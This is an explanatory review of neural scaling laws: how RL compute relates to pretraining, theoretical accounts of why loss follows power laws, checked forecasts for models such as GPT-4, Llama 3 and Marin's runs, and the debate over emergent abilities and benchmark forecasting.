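Khatri and colleagues did not vary the amount of pretraining, so their curves cannot show how to divide a budget between pretraining and RL. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this question in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They used chess because small models can play it reasonably well and a program can check every move. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then used RL on chess puzzles. A model received a reward only if every move in its solution was right.

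From 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, they fitted

R = f(pretraining loss) + g(N, T) × log₁₀(CRL / Cref),

where T is the number of pretraining tokens, CRL is the RL compute and Cref is a fixed reference amount. The first term is the success rate at the reference amount, and g is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. This is a straight line on a logarithmic axis, which approximates the middle of an S-curve. Shen and colleagues chose it because most of their runs stopped before the flattening that would reveal a ceiling.

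Models with a lower pretraining loss did better after RL. At the highest RL compute, ranking the models by loss gave almost the same order as ranking them by success rate (a rank correlation of 0.99). Models pretrained on more tokens also improved faster during RL. With a small total budget, it was best to use nearly all the compute for pretraining, since RL did little for weakly pretrained models. As the budget grew, the best share for RL rose, from 5% to 32% for the model with 20 million parameters.

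RL mostly improved success in a single attempt. For the larger models, it hardly changed the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, and more pretraining often raised that chance further. On hard puzzles, RL sometimes made the model more likely to choose a correct move that it had almost never chosen before, but it also made wrong moves more likely. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports a better result for a commercial model, with success rates on the training tasks rising linearly with the logarithm of the number of RL steps, both for one attempt and for 16.

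Shen's group found the same pattern in a language model with 1 billion parameters, which they pretrained on text rich in mathematics and tested at 14 stages between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. This makes it more plausible that the chess results carry over to language. But all 14 versions came from one pretraining run, in which loss fell as tokens accumulated, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of lower loss from the effect of more tokens. It also cannot show whether loss predicts success among models with different designs or data.

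### Differences from pretraining laws

A success rate cannot exceed 100%, so a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis must eventually bend, but it is hard to know when. Cheng and colleagues fitted both a straight line and an S-curve to two RL runs. The two curves were nearly indistinguishable over the fitted range, so the fits could not show which one each run would follow. When training was extended to almost twice the compute, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on mathematics and code flattened as the S-curve predicted.

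When forecasting performance, the choice of score can matter as much as the choice of curve. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents at Google DeepMind to play two video games. Raw game scores did not extrapolate reliably. When they converted the scores to Elo ratings, which depend on how often one agent beats another, performance rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, and forecasts held for up to a hundred times more compute. The agents were not language models, and the best model size in one game did not grow steadily with compute. Zheng's group argue that scaling laws need not exist for every RL environment.

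RL curves also depend heavily on the set of tasks. In OpenAI's 2020 experiments, the loss on books and Wikipedia fell in parallel with the loss on the training text. RL on mathematics does not affect other tasks as uniformly. Cheng's group trained two models, Qwen and Gemma, on the same mathematics problems, and on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding tasks can help. When *CUA-Gym* (2026) trained a model to operate a computer, runs with 1,400 and 3,000 tasks levelled off near the starting score, while a run with 12,000 rose higher and was still improving.

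The tested ranges are also shorter. The 2020 compute law covered eight orders of magnitude. Khatri's longest curve covers less than two, from the first fitted point to the end of the run, and its forecast extended to only twice the compute of the fitted data.

### The return on RL compute

*How Well Does RL Scale?*, an October 2025 essay by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, argues that RL yields very little per unit of compute. Ord compared the slopes of OpenAI's two o1 graphs. A 100-fold increase in inference compute raised accuracy on AIME from about 20% to 80%, while a 100-fold increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Since the RL line is half as steep, going from 20% to 80% through RL would take two successive 100-fold increases, or 10,000 times the compute. A later graph for o3, the successor to o1, is roughly consistent with this estimate, since accuracy rose from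 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

Ord then extended the comparison to pretraining. Each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the one before. By two outside estimates, matching the improvement from one such step would take about 1,000 times more inference compute. If RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, it would take a million times more RL compute. RL needs more compute than pretraining partly because the model gets one reward for thousands of generated tokens, whereas in pretraining it learns from every token.

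On this account, RL improved models for little extra compute only because companies started with so little of it. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, ten times more RL raises the total by about 9%. If RL already uses as much as pretraining, as a chart from Elon Musk's company xAI suggested for its Grok 4 model, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Ord expected further gains to come mainly from longer reasoning, which a company has to pay for at every use.

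Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that inference compute is often cheaper for tasks a model can already solve. But it calls the evidence on RL limited, since Ord had to read slopes from a few points on unnumbered axes. Better methods can also change the slope. In Khatri's experiments, ScaleRL's curve was more than twice as steep as that of GRPO, a widely used algorithm, though the experiments used much less compute than o1 or o3. OpenAI had little reason to economise on RL while it was a small part of the budget.

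Epoch AI also expects the cost of long reasoning to fall quickly. To reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed 5 million that December, at about a third of the cost. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold each year, though it warns that benchmarks may overstate the ability of small models. Companies can also train models to reason more briefly. Meta penalised Muse Spark for long reasoning, and on some tests the model learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens.

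Khatri's results also weaken Ord's extrapolation. With a fixed recipe and set of tasks, accuracy flattens at a ceiling, so it would not stay on the straight line through a million-fold increase in compute. Raising the ceiling takes a larger model, longer answers or a better method, and the slope measured on o1 may not apply after such a change. The million-fold figure is therefore a poor guide to what RL can achieve. But Ord's point about budgets does not depend on that figure, because once RL accounts for most of the training compute, doing ten times more RL makes training cost nearly ten times as much.

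## Theories of why loss follows a power law

In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) wrote that a theory of scaling laws would have to explain why the loss follows a power law, what sets the exponent, why the law holds over so many orders of magnitude, where it ends, and why different architectures have similar exponents.

### Skills learned in order of frequency

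The simplest account treats what a model learns as a long list of separate skills, such as recalling a fact or continuing a numbered list. Suppose that the fraction of tokens requiring the k-th most common skill is proportional to 1/k^(1+α), and that lacking a skill adds the same penalty every time a token requires it. If a model has learned the n most common skills, its avoidable loss is proportional to the combined frequency of all the others:

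Σ 1/k^(1+α), summed over k > n, ≈ 1/(α × n^α).

The avoidable loss is therefore a power of n. With α = 0.1, doubling the number of skills cuts it by 7%. The power law depends on how the skills' frequencies fall. If each skill were half as common as the one before, every new skill would halve the avoidable loss, so the loss would fall exponentially.

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) call these skills quanta and relate the number learned, n, to parameters and data. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the parameter count N, and the exponent for parameters is α. If a model needs some minimum number of examples to learn a skill, the rarest skill it can learn has a frequency proportional to 1/D, where D is the amount of training data. Then n grows as D^(1/(1+α)), and the exponent for data is α/(1+α).

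To test the idea, Michaud's group built a dataset that satisfies its assumptions. It has 500 small tasks, whose frequencies follow a power law with α = 0.4. Each task is to determine whether three particular bits contain an odd or even number of ones. The networks tended to learn each task abruptly, once they had enough neurons or examples, but the average loss fell smoothly, roughly as a power law. The exponent for training steps was 0.45 instead of the predicted 0.29, because the networks learned rare tasks sooner than expected. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) notes that the theory usually underestimates this exponent. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) tested an equivalent formula for data on five artificial datasets, and its predictions were within 0.03 of the measured exponents.

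The theory is harder to test on real text because nobody has a list of the skills needed to predict it. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that a small Pythia model predicted confidently and grouped together those that would change the model's parameters in similar ways during training, assuming that tokens in the same group rely on the same skill. From the loss of the Pythia models, they expected the group sizes to fall with rank along a line of slope −1.08 on log-log axes, and they measured −1.24. But the measurement is far too imprecise to confirm the theory. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, and even 0.2 allows α to be anything from 0.04 to 0.44, so halving the avoidable loss could take 5 times as many parameters or 30 million times as many. The method was also inaccurate on the artificial tasks, where it gave about −1.1 when the true slope was −1.4.

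The theory also implies that the exponent for data is always smaller than the exponent for parameters. The published Chinchilla fit is consistent with this, but the corrected fit and OpenAI's 2020 fits are not. Michaud and colleagues acknowledged that the loss on most tokens falls gradually over several model sizes. This is compatible with the theory only if most tokens depend on several skills, and they thought a smooth process might be a simpler explanation.

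### The dimension of the data

Sharma and Kaplan began with geometry. Suppose a model has to approximate a smooth function on a cube with d dimensions. It cuts the cube into small cells with sides of length s and uses a separate linear approximation in each. There are s^−d cells, and each needs a fixed number of parameters, so N is proportional to s^−d. A linear approximation misses only the curvature, so the error within a cell is proportional to s² and the squared error to s⁴. Writing s in terms of N gives

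L − L∞ ∝ N^(−4/d).

Cross-entropy loss behaves like squared error near its floor. Many neural networks compute functions made of linear pieces. For real data, d is the intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways the features relevant to the task can vary. For images, it can be much smaller than the number of pixels.

This would explain why architectures share exponents, since d depends mainly on the data and the task. It would also explain why the laws hold over a long range. OpenAI's exponent of 0.076 for parameters implies d ≈ 53, and in 53 dimensions, halving the size of the cells takes 2⁵³, or about 9 × 10¹⁵, times as many parameters.

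Sharma and Kaplan tested the formula by training networks to imitate randomly generated networks with 2 to 19 inputs. They estimated d separately, from the distances between neighbouring points in the trained networks' internal activations, and the estimates closely matched 4/α. When they replaced the squared error with other powers of the error, the exponent changed as predicted. Results from a simple image classifier also fit the formula quite well.

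The theory fit language models less well. In a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters, the measured dimension was at least 90, not the predicted 53. Strictly, the theory gives only a minimum of 4/d for the exponent, where d is the dimension, because the data may have simpler structure that a network can exploit. For d = 90 the minimum is 0.044, which is so low that the theory rules out very little. The estimates of dimension were also unreliable above about 20.

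The discrepancy is larger with later fits. The formula describes how the loss approaches its floor, but OpenAI's language fit did not include a floor. The corrected Chinchilla fit did, and its exponent of 0.348 implies a dimension of only 11 or 12. Barkeshli and colleagues object more generally that text consists of discrete tokens, which do not obviously lie on any smooth surface.

The formula can also be used to infer the dimension from a measured exponent. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) does this for a chemistry model, using its data exponent of 0.54 to infer a dimension of at least about 7.4. But as Sharma and Kaplan pointed out, the theory is circular unless someone also measures the dimension independently.

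### Four regimes

In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, including Sharma and Kaplan, extended the geometric account to cover data as well as model size. They distinguished four regimes, depending on which resource grows and whether the other is the bottleneck.

| Growing resource | Other resource is the bottleneck (variance-limited) | Other resource is plentiful (resolution-limited) |
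|---|---|---|
| Training data, D | Loss approaches its limit as 1/D | Exponent depends on the data |
| Model width | Loss approaches its limit as 1/width | Exponent depends on the data |

As a model of fixed size gets more data, its loss approaches the lowest possible at that size. The remaining gap comes from random variation in the sample and shrinks as 1/D, as Kaplan and colleagues had assumed in their combined equation for size and data. The Chinchilla equation has no 1/D regime, because its exponent for data is constant.

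If the growing resource is itself the bottleneck, the exponent depends on the dimension of the data, as in the argument about cells. The two kinds of scaling can occur together. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) explains that in linear models one resource always limits the loss and has an exponent specific to the data, while the other has an exponent of 1.

Bahri and colleagues found all four regimes in models with random or pretrained features, and tested the predictions on a range of standard networks and datasets. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) cautions that it is unclear how such theories carry over to large language models.

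### Superposition

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, looked for the cause in how a model stores what it has learned. A model represents each feature, such as a word or a concept, as a direction in a space with as many dimensions as the model's width, m. Only m directions can be at right angles to one another, but a model with a width of a few thousand has to represent more than 50,000 tokens. Researchers call it superposition when a model represents more features than it has dimensions. The directions then overlap, so the features interfere with one another. If the directions are spread out as evenly as possible, the squared overlap between any two is about 1/m, so doubling the width halves the interference.

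Liu and colleagues trained a small network to compress 10,240 features into a narrower layer and recover them. By adjusting weight decay, they made it either keep only the most common features or store nearly all features with some overlap. When the network kept only the most common features, the loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did, as in the skill account. When it stored nearly all features, the loss fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the width of the narrower layer, whether the frequencies followed a power law, an exponential or a straight line. Only very unequal frequencies gave a different exponent.

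Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The overlaps between token directions fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width, and the size-dependent part of the loss fell as m^−0.91. This is close to the prediction, but the wider models in these families are also deeper, so some of the fall in loss may be due to depth. They could not derive the exponent for parameter count because they did not know how the loss depends on depth.

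Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, filled that gap with a formula that also covers depth and training time:

L = L∞ + a/m + b/ℓ + c/τ^(1/3).

Here ℓ is the number of layers and τ is training time, measured as the sum of the learning rates over all steps. The depth term follows from assuming that the layers make similar small corrections whose errors average out. The time term comes from softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. As the predictions become more confident, the training signal weakens, and Liu and Gore argue that this gives an exponent of 1/3 for a wide range of data.

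The familiar laws follow from this formula. N is about 12m²ℓ, and the best shape keeps the ratio of width to depth constant. N therefore grows as m³, and both size terms fall as N^(−1/3). If the model trains on the text only once, τ is roughly proportional to D, which gives an exponent of 1/3 for data too. With equal exponents, N and D should both grow as the square root of compute, as in the Chinchilla rule, and the reducible loss should fall as C^(−1/6).

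The corrected Chinchilla exponents of 0.35 and 0.37 are close to 1/3, but they appeared before Liu and Gore proposed the theory, so the theory did not predict them in advance. In their new fits, Liu and Gore mostly fixed the exponents at the theoretical values and adjusted only the coefficients. When they let the time exponent vary for four Pythia models, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37.

If the theory is right, better data and designs will change the coefficients but not the exponents, much as Hestness and colleagues found when they changed their network designs. Liu and Gore also suggest that pretraining is limited by the number of steps and not fundamentally by the supply of unique text. The experiments on repeated text are evidence against a strong version of this claim, because extra passes over the same text soon became less valuable.

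### Power laws without power laws in the data

Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether the data has to contain a power law for the loss to follow one. They generated a random graph of about 8,000 points and 50,000 links, and sampled random walks that moved from each point to any of its neighbours with equal probability. They treated each point as a token and trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next token in a walk. Neither the graph nor the walks contained a power law, but the loss still followed one. A power law with a floor fitted the loss better than the best exponential curve did, with a squared error about 7 times smaller for model size and 24 times smaller for the amount of data.

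Next they made the data steadily more like language, generating text from the frequencies of pairs of neighbouring tokens and then from small transformers trained on web pages. The table gives average exponents for two-layer transformers trained with similar settings.

| Training data | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Text generated from token pairs | 0.98 | 0.55 |
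| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Real web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The random walks show that loss can follow a power law even when the data contains none. The statistics of language may still affect the exponents for language models, and the table suggests that the data matters a great deal. These results pose a problem for Liu and Gore's argument but do not refute it, because the argument assumes that the model can predict most tokens confidently. That is impossible when the next step is a random choice among a dozen neighbours.

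Training choices can also affect the exponent. In another set of runs on web text, with standard initial values, a longer context and larger batches, the exponent for model size was 0.35 instead of 0.50. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) says that exponents can also depend on how researchers preprocess the data. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that the power law for model size might disappear if models of every size were tuned perfectly, because small models often fail to learn solutions that they could represent.

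### Calculating an exponent from text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, came closest to predicting an exponent in advance. They assume that more text mainly helps a model use words further back. The correlation between tokens n places apart weakens as n^−β, while the random noise in a sample of D tokens shrinks as D^(−1/2). A model can learn from a correlation only if it stands out from the noise, so the usable distance grows as D^(1/(2β)). The uncertainty about the next token, given the previous n, falls toward its floor as n^−γ. Combining the two gives

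L − L∞ ∝ D^(−γ/(2β)).

For TinyStories, a collection of short machine-written stories, Cagnetta and colleagues measured β = 0.88 and γ = 0.325. A model must therefore train on 3.4 times as much text to use words twice as far back, and doing so cuts the reducible loss by 20%. The predicted exponent is 0.185 for TinyStories and 0.141 for a collection of Wikipedia articles. Both predictions agreed, within the margin of error and over most of the range, with the loss curves of transformers the group trained on different amounts of text.

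The prediction depends partly on training, since the group had to estimate γ from the losses of trained models. But γ was nearly the same for several architectures, and one well-trained model is enough to measure it. The prediction is still a much stronger test than fitting an exponent and explaining it afterwards.

The exponents that Cagnetta's group predicts from the statistics of text are only about half of Liu and Gore's 1/3. Liu and Gore suggest that both theories may be right, with text statistics setting the exponent early in training and softmax setting it later. The experiments also differ. Cagnetta's group made the amount of text the only bottleneck, whereas in single-pass training more text also means more steps. Nobody has yet tested either explanation by following one set of models from the first regime into the second.

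### Where the laws should break

Sharma and Kaplan expected the power law for model size to end when the model runs out of data or reaches the entropy of the text. They argued that the size of the largest model that still follows the law grows exponentially with d, the intrinsic dimension of the data. They roughly confirmed this in their artificial experiments, using an arbitrary loss as a stand-in for the entropy. For language, d is too uncertain to calculate a useful limit.

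According to Cagnetta's theory, the loss should stop following the power law when the usable distance reaches the model's context length. In the Wikipedia articles, the correlations also begin to weaken at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, so the exponent should change once a model has trained on enough text to use words that far back. The experiments reached distances of only a few tens of tokens, while current models can have contexts of more than 100,000. An exponent measured at short distances may therefore be a poor guide to how the loss of current models will fall.

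Liu and colleagues expect widening models to become inefficient, because each doubling of the width halves only the part of the loss that depends on width, and that part keeps getting smaller. They note that models with more than about 70 billion parameters have grown mainly in depth, and expect depth to matter more in those models. Researchers cannot use any of these theories to calculate a new model's coefficients or irreducible loss from first principles, so a company planning a large training run still has to extrapolate from smaller runs.

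## Forecasts of large models, checked after training

Curves that fit the same small runs can diverge at larger scale, so checking a forecast against a large run tests a scaling law more strictly than checking how well it fits the small ones. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that errors in the exponent matter more the further the forecast extends. If the fitted exponent is off by 0.01, the forecast of the reducible loss is off by about 2% after a tenfold increase in compute and about 10% after a ten-thousandfold increase. An error in the estimated irreducible loss adds to the forecast error, and a change in data or training method can shift the whole curve.

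### GPT-3 and the 2020 curve

OpenAI published its scaling laws in January 2020 and GPT-3 in May. For the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens, partly to test whether the loss would keep falling as a power law. They plotted the loss of these models and six tiny ones against compute. The lowest loss at each level of compute stayed close to a power law for two orders of magnitude beyond the earlier experiments.

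Brown and colleagues saw at most a slight departure from the line, but a slight departure can correspond to a lot of compute. With an exponent of 0.05, a run whose loss is 1% above the line has the same loss as a run on the line that used 18% less compute.

GPT-3 also did not test the 2020 laws for compute and data at the scale where they contradict each other, which would have been the most informative test. Its training took about 3,600 PF-days, roughly a third of the compute needed to reach that scale. Its loss was close to the 2020 curve, but that comparison tested only whether one way of training would keep improving at the same rate, not whether it was the best way. According to Hoffmann and colleagues' later analysis, GPT-3 was far too large for the compute used to train it.

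### GPT-4's loss and coding score

OpenAI extrapolated much further for GPT-4. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company forecast the model's final loss by fitting a power law with a floor to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run, and the final loss was very close to the curve. OpenAI measured the loss on its own computer code, which was not in the training data.

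OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss was also a check on the training run. A run of this size was too expensive to tune by trial and error, so OpenAI had developed training methods that behaved predictably across scales. A loss well above the forecast would have given the engineers a reason to look for a fault. That also made the forecast a weaker test of the scaling law, because the engineers could have blamed a miss on the training instead of the law. Outsiders can't repeat the calculation, since OpenAI kept GPT-4's size, compute and data secret.

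OpenAI also forecast how well GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems with automatic tests. The pass rate on a problem is the share of the model's attempts that pass the tests. Averaged over problems, its logarithm followed

−(average of log pass rate) = α × C⁻ᵏ,

where α and k are positive constants. The logarithm gives a lot of weight to rare successes. Suppose a model solves one problem in 50% of its attempts and another in 1%. If the second rate doubles to 2%, the ordinary average only rises from 25.5% to 26%, but the average logarithm improves as much as if the first rate had doubled to 100%. Forecasters can therefore measure progress in small models that hardly ever succeed. But the average logarithm does not determine the score that people usually quote, which for GPT-4 was 67%.

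OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and registered its forecasts before training ended. It based them on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI published a graph for only one group, the third easiest, where the forecast was very accurate. It said the other forecasts were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. Leaving out the hardest problems was reasonable, because if small models never solve a problem, there is no pass rate to extrapolate. But a forecast of new abilities would be most valuable on those problems.

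Extrapolation would have wrongly predicted a fall in accuracy on another task, Hindsight Neglect. The task came from a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Accuracy had fallen as OpenAI's earlier models grew, but it rose with GPT-4.

### Llama 3's two-step forecast

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used small models to choose the size of its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, and to forecast that model's benchmark scores. Meta trained the small models on budgets of 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² operations.

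In Meta's small runs, the best number of training tokens grew as C^0.53, where C is the number of operations used in training. For the planned budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, Meta's extrapolation gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. The published constants have only two digits and give about 10.5 trillion tokens. An exponent of 0.538 would account for the whole difference, so at this budget, raising the exponent by less than 0.01 adds almost 60% to the recommended number of tokens.

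The benchmark forecast had two steps:

- Meta fitted a line relating compute to the negative log probability that a model gave to the correct answers, using only the small models.
- It then fitted an S-shaped curve relating that log probability to accuracy. For this it added the older Llama 2 models, which had used far more compute than the small ones.

Meta showed the result for one benchmark, ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. The forecast was slightly below the large model's actual score.

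The forecast is less impressive than it sounds. The first step extrapolated by a factor of 3,800 in compute, but the second extrapolated by a factor of only about 50, from the largest Llama 2 model to Llama 3. The S-curve also flattens near 100%, and the finished Llama 3 assistant answered 96.9% of the questions correctly, so even a fairly large error in the first step would have changed the forecast very little.

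### Forecasts registered in advance

The best published case since then comes from Marin, a project that trains language models in the open. Marin's *About Delphi* describes a suite of models trained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations. Marin fitted a scaling law to the smaller models and registered a forecast of the final loss for the largest, which had 25 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens. The loss was within 0.2% of the forecast, although the model took 300 times as much compute to train as those used to fit the scaling law.

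The corrected Chinchilla equation gives a rough idea of how accurate this forecast is. It predicts a loss of 2.04 nats for a model of this size trained on this much text, and 0.22 of those nats are reducible. An error of 0.2% is therefore 0.004 nats, about the effect of a 10% change in compute. That is very accurate for an extrapolation over a factor of 300.

Marin also trained a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active for each token. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, reports that the team forecast a loss of 2.252 before launch and that the run reached a lower loss, which is a better result than predicted but still a forecasting error.

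*Universal scaling law* (2026) forecasts the final loss of a much larger model, Microsoft's MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. It fits one curve to the whole course of training of five smaller models and to the first 3 of 95 measurements from MAI-Base-2 itself. The forecast extrapolated by a factor of about 130 in compute and was within 0.3% of the actual loss. It was made after Microsoft had finished the run, so the method could have been adjusted to fit the known result. The three early measurements came from the first 23% of training, so a company could use the method only after starting the large run. The forecast could still help the company decide whether to continue.

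### Emergent abilities

None of these loss forecasts shows what the model will be able to do. Kaplan and colleagues suspected in 2020 that a smooth fall in loss might hide abrupt changes. Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of apparent examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones.

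GPT-3 models could hardly add or subtract three-digit numbers until they reached 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² operations did no better than guessing, while models with 30 to 50 times as much compute did far better. GPT-3 also failed a test of judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that the architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google later got above-chance results with PaLM, a model of the same general kind trained with about eight times as much compute.

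Wei and colleagues thought better data could lower these thresholds. If abilities can appear without warning, a company could train a model with a dangerous ability that none of its smaller models had shown.

### The metric objection

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps come mostly from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is n tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability p. If the tokens are independent, the chance that the whole answer is right is

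exact match = pⁿ.

The table applies this to an answer of 20 tokens.

| Probability of getting each token right | Loss per answer token (nats) | Wrong tokens, on average | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.357 | 6 | 0.08% |
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 4 | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.2 | 82% |

As accuracy per token rises from 0.90 to 0.99, the exact-match score rises from 12% to 82%. The earlier improvement from 0.70 to 0.80 barely changes the score. On a test with 100 questions, a model with 0.70 accuracy per token would nearly always score zero, so someone who saw only the scores would conclude that it had no ability.

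Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. The jumps disappeared when they counted the wrong digits in each answer instead of requiring the whole answer to be right. When they kept the strict score but used many more test problems, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of published claims of emergence on BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, involved one of two strict measures, exact match or multiple-choice accuracy.

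Wei's group had anticipated part of this objection. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers fell even while the scores stayed near chance. But they considered the explanation incomplete, because many of the jumps occurred on classification tasks, where the model only chooses one label and errors can't accumulate over a long answer.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on MMLU began to rise once the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. The same turning point appeared with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score (the squared error of the model's probabilities). In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained models on addition several times, changing only the random seed. The results fell into separate clusters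 even under a continuous measure. For such tasks, a forecast can at best give the probability that a large run will succeed.

Strict scoring therefore explains many of the jumps, especially in arithmetic, but probably not all. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) raises the question of whether an ability that appears abruptly under one measure and gradually under another should still count as emergent, which is largely a matter of definition. The strict score is often the one that matters to users, because a program with one wrong token may not run. A smooth curve for per-token accuracy helps predict that score only if the per-token forecast is precise. In the example, a forecaster who expects a per-token accuracy of 0.95 when it is actually 0.96 will predict a score of 36% instead of 44%.

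### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found another difficulty, which is that multiple-choice scores also depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options. A model gets a question right if it gives the correct option a higher probability than every wrong option. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 0.02 and the most likely wrong option 0.01, while a larger model gives them 0.04 and 0.05. The larger model has a lower loss on the correct option but gets the question wrong.

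"Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?" measured how closely performance on each question followed compute in five families of models. On ARC Challenge, the log probability of the correct option had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. For its probability relative to the other options, the correlation was that high for only about 40% of the questions, and accuracy followed compute even less closely. Using the Brier score did not solve the problem, although it had smoothed out jumps in performance in Schaeffer's earlier study. These scores also depend on the wrong options, so a forecaster would have to predict how the probabilities of those options change with scale. Averaging over many questions removes some of this noise, so a total score can still be easier to predict than the result on any single question.

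### How regular are benchmark scores?

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported predictable scaling. Only 18 (39%) improved smoothly along the expected curve as the loss fell. On the others, performance got worse, went up and down, was very noisy, showed no trend or jumped suddenly.

Experimental details could also change the result. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, one training dataset looked better than another when Lourie and colleagues measured the loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on computer code. They also compared two research groups' results on ten tasks that both had used. On one, a set of common-sense questions, the scores rose and fell in one group's experiments but followed a clean curve in the other's.

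The figure of 39% is the share of tasks that followed one particular kind of curve, not the share of forecasts that came true. A sudden jump counted as irregular even if an S-curve would have described it well. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, used a curve that can take this shape. Their team at Apple trained models with up to 17 billion parameters in 130 experiments and fitted

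−log Q = A / C^α,

where Q is accuracy, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled Q so that guessing counted as zero.

The exact-match formula leads to the same law. If the loss on each answer token falls as k × C^−α, an answer of n tokens is entirely right with probability Q = e^(−n × k × C^−α), so −log Q is n × k × C^−α. A score can therefore jump and still be predictable if the small models' scores are accurate enough to fit the curve.

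The Apple team fitted the law to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and used it to predict runs up to 6.7 times larger. The error averaged 2.0 percentage points across 12 benchmarks, ranging from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. A more flexible curve with a bend in it averaged 2.5 points, and each curve was more accurate on six of the benchmarks. The direct law was also more accurate than two-step forecasts like Meta's, in which errors from the first step carry over into the second.

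Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored within five points of chance because their results were too noisy. Their law therefore describes how an ability improves once scores are clearly above chance, but doesn't predict when that will happen. They also extrapolated much less far than OpenAI did in its thousandfold forecast for HumanEval.

Krajewski's team and Lourie's group disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Krajewski's team used 12 popular benchmarks, one training recipe and, for the main law, a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, while Lourie's group looked at more varied tasks and compared models trained on different text. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that pretraining loss tracks ability well across changes in size, architecture and even tokeniser, as long as the pretraining data stays the same. A company that scales up a single recipe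 can therefore expect its scores to follow a more regular trend than someone comparing models from different companies would find.

### Forecasting with a neural network

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, used a small neural network instead of choosing a formula. They trained it on 9,504 records of how accuracy changed during training, from 144 runs and 66 tasks. For a new run, the network takes as input the accuracy on a task over the first 20% of training, along with the probabilities that the language model gave to 256,000 individual tokens. It then predicts the accuracy for the rest of the run.

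The average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-curve fitted to the average loss, even though the S-curve had the advantage of using the true future loss. Its error was about four times as large on unfamiliar model families as on repeats of familiar runs with a new random seed.

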